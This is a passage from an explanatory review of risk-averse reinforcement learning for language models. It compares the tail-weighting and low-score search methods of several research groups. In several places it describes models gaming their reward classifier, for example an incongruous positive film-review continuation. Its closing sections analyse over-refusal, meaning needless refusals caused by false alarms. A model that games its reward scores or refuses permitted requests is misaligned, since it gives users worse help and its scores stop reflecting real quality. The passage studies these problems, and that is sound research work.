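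CVaR weakens the incentive to find exploits that earn extremely high scores. Raising a bad output's score to 100 helps no more than raising it comfortably above the threshold, whereas an ordinary average would reward the higher score more. But a harmful output also needs less disguise, because it only has to score above the lowest twentieth, not at the top of the range. The threshold rises as the tail improves, so training moves on to outputs that were unremarkable at the start.

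### Gains by the training score

Chaudhary and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on batches of 128 continuations. After 30 steps on whole batches, they gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring 40% on film reviews and 20% on online comments. They also tried a larger set of web text, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on the reviews.

The "tail" in their main results consists of the *prompts* that the classifier scored worst before the model had written anything. The results therefore describe how each model continues gloomy or hostile text. A toxic continuation of a polite comment falls outside them. Higher scores are better:

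| Task and model | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Positive film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Non-toxic online comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Non-toxic web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The two toxicity gains are much larger than the variation between the three training runs. The GPT-2 gain on film reviews is only about twice its standard error, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run.

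The same classifier supplied the reward and measured success, so the measurements could not expose its errors. The published examples suggest some real improvement. One prompt began by calling something "stupid, unthinking". The ordinarily trained model added more insults, while the risk-averse one moved on to a call for accountability. Another prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored this well above the ordinary model's continuation because it was positive, as the task required, but no reviewer would write it after those complaints. The researchers did rule out the crude exploit of repeating words like "great".

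Liu and colleagues define the tail differently. They draw 64 responses to each prompt and average the scores of the lowest-scoring share. All 64 have the same prompt, so an arbitrary offset in that prompt's scores can't affect which responses fall in the tail. Their main contribution is a single model that takes the risk level $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be. For comparison, they trained separate models at fixed values of $\alpha$ with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

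The table shows fixed-level results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Training at $\alpha = 0.1$ concentrates on the worst tenth of the model's responses, while training at 0.9 uses nearly all of them. Higher values in the table are again better.

| Task | Trained at 0.1: worst 20% | Trained at 0.9: worst 20% | Trained at 0.1: worst 80% | Trained at 0.9: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
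| Harmless replies | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Non-toxic web text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

At face value, the cautious models did much better on the worst fifth of responses in every task, and they scored lower across the broader range only on film reviews, where the score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. But each score came from the same reward or cost model that guided training.

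The figures also have two problems. The film-review scores are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. But for the model trained at 0.9, Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.69 for the worst 60% of responses and 0.89 for the worst 80%, which would require the responses in between to average 1.49. Also, between Pythia-70M and a model forty times its size, all sixty fixed-level results improve by the same amount within each task, to the last printed digit: 0.05 for harmless replies, 0.01 for film reviews and 0.005 for web text. Separately trained models should not differ so uniformly. Without an explanation for these patterns, the table is weak evidence for both the gain and the drawback.

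Liu and colleagues did add an independent judge, Google's language model Gemma 4 31B, which rated the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On harmful requests, the untrained model never scored higher than the risk-conditioned one. But the comparison didn't include a model with ordinary reward training, so it shows that training helped without showing whether weighting the tail contributed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a learned score can lead to reward hacking and suggest computing CVaR from human scores instead.

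One of their examples shows why that would be useful. When asked how to poison a boss, their model at a moderate level of caution first refused, then advised finding "another way to get the job done" legally and asking the boss for help. The cost model gave this muddled response a score of 2.75, while the worst 80% of the untrained model's responses averaged −2.33.

### Harms too rare to sample

Many harms are much rarer than the 20 catastrophes in 1,000 used in the example. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B,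 the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A separate model, trained to judge harmful answers, decided which answers counted as harmful, and its false alarms add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would report harm for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Given the Olmo result, false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the Llama figure unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

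Such harms get little weight in a 5% tail even with a perfect reward model. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs gets 0.2% of the tail's weight. If a developer estimates CVaR from 64 responses, as Liu and colleagues did, there is a 99.4% chance that none contains the harm. Lowering $\alpha$ gives the harm more weight but also increases the number of samples needed to find it.

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, looks for low-scoring outputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly suppresses a bad output only when the model happens to produce it, which becomes less common as the model improves. RePULSe trains a second language model to produce outputs in proportion to

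$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta\, s(x,y)}$$

where $p$ is the main model's probability of the output, $s$ is its score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours low scores. Training then makes those outputs less likely in the main model, alongside the usual training for high scores. Arbitrary offsets don't affect this search, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights equally.

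The search can find rare harms that the reward model scores low, but it cannot target harms that the model mistakenly scores higher. It may also magnify false alarms. Best-of-N tends to select outputs that the reward model overrates, and by the same reasoning a search for the lowest scores tends to select outputs that the model underrates.

Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on a toy problem. DistilGPT2, a small language model, added at most two tokens to "This man is a", and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They measured success independently of the classifier, by the probability that the model produced a word from a fixed list of swear words and insults. The outputs were short enough to calculate this probability directly. Ordinary methods soon stopped reducing it, while RePULSe continued to reduce it and ended far lower with nearly the same average reward. This is good evidence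 that searching for low scores suppresses real instances of a recognisable fault, though a word list can't show whether subtler insults took their place.

Their larger tests used models with 135 million and about a billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them requests for harmful help. An output now counted as bad if the training reward model scored it below −5 or −7, depending on the setting. The researchers set these thresholds low, which missed some undesirable outputs, because higher ones would have counted many nonsensical or irrelevant outputs as harmful.

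By this measure, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than the alternatives, even though the main model received half as many updates. It also seemed to reduce the success of an attack that adds a specially chosen string of tokens to a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with CVaR. For the smaller model, they calculated it from the worst 0.01% of 50,000 outputs, only five per training run, so a few missed harms could change the figure a lot. All of these tests, including the attacks, used the training reward model to judge success.

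### The price of caution

Average scores were higher when Chaudhary and colleagues weighted the tail than under ordinary training, though each comparison comes from a single run. The average film-review score for GPT-J rose from 1.01 to 1.24, and the web-text score for GPT-2 rose from 4.29 to 4.58. But perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a fixed set of real texts, was between 4% and 7% higher. Perplexity doesn't depend on the reward classifier, so it is better evidence of a small loss in ordinary language ability. A more cautious setting, which narrowed training on film reviews from the worst 40% to the worst 20%, raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

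Zhao and colleagues show that when training includes a KL penalty, reducing bad outputs beyond a certain point must lower the average return, which is the score minus that penalty. Among the models with the highest possible average return, some model has the fewest bad outputs. Any model with even fewer must have a lower average return, because otherwise it would belong to that group. In practice, putting too much weight on suppressing low scores noticeably lowered the average.

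None of these experiments measured needless refusals, the most obvious harm from false alarms. Some only asked models to continue film reviews or web text, which gives them little reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues scored only harmfulness in their test on harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would probably do well. Zhao and colleagues included ordinary questions in training and testing but don't report how often the models refused them. In their published examples, the trained models still explain how to clear a drain and why drinking water is healthy.

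Whether the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of removing catastrophes depends on how common catastrophes are. In the medicine example, suppose training turns the ten false alarms into refusals with a true quality of 2. That lowers average quality over the 1,000 answers by 0.05 points, while turning 15 catastrophes into acceptable answers raises it by 1.6. If the same training removed only one catastrophe in 10,000 answers, the gain would be 0.01 points, about a fifth of the loss from refusals. The gain and loss are equal at roughly one catastrophe removed per 2,100 answers. That figure assumes a catastrophe counts as −100. At −10,000, the gain from removing one in 10,000 would be about twenty times the loss from refusals.
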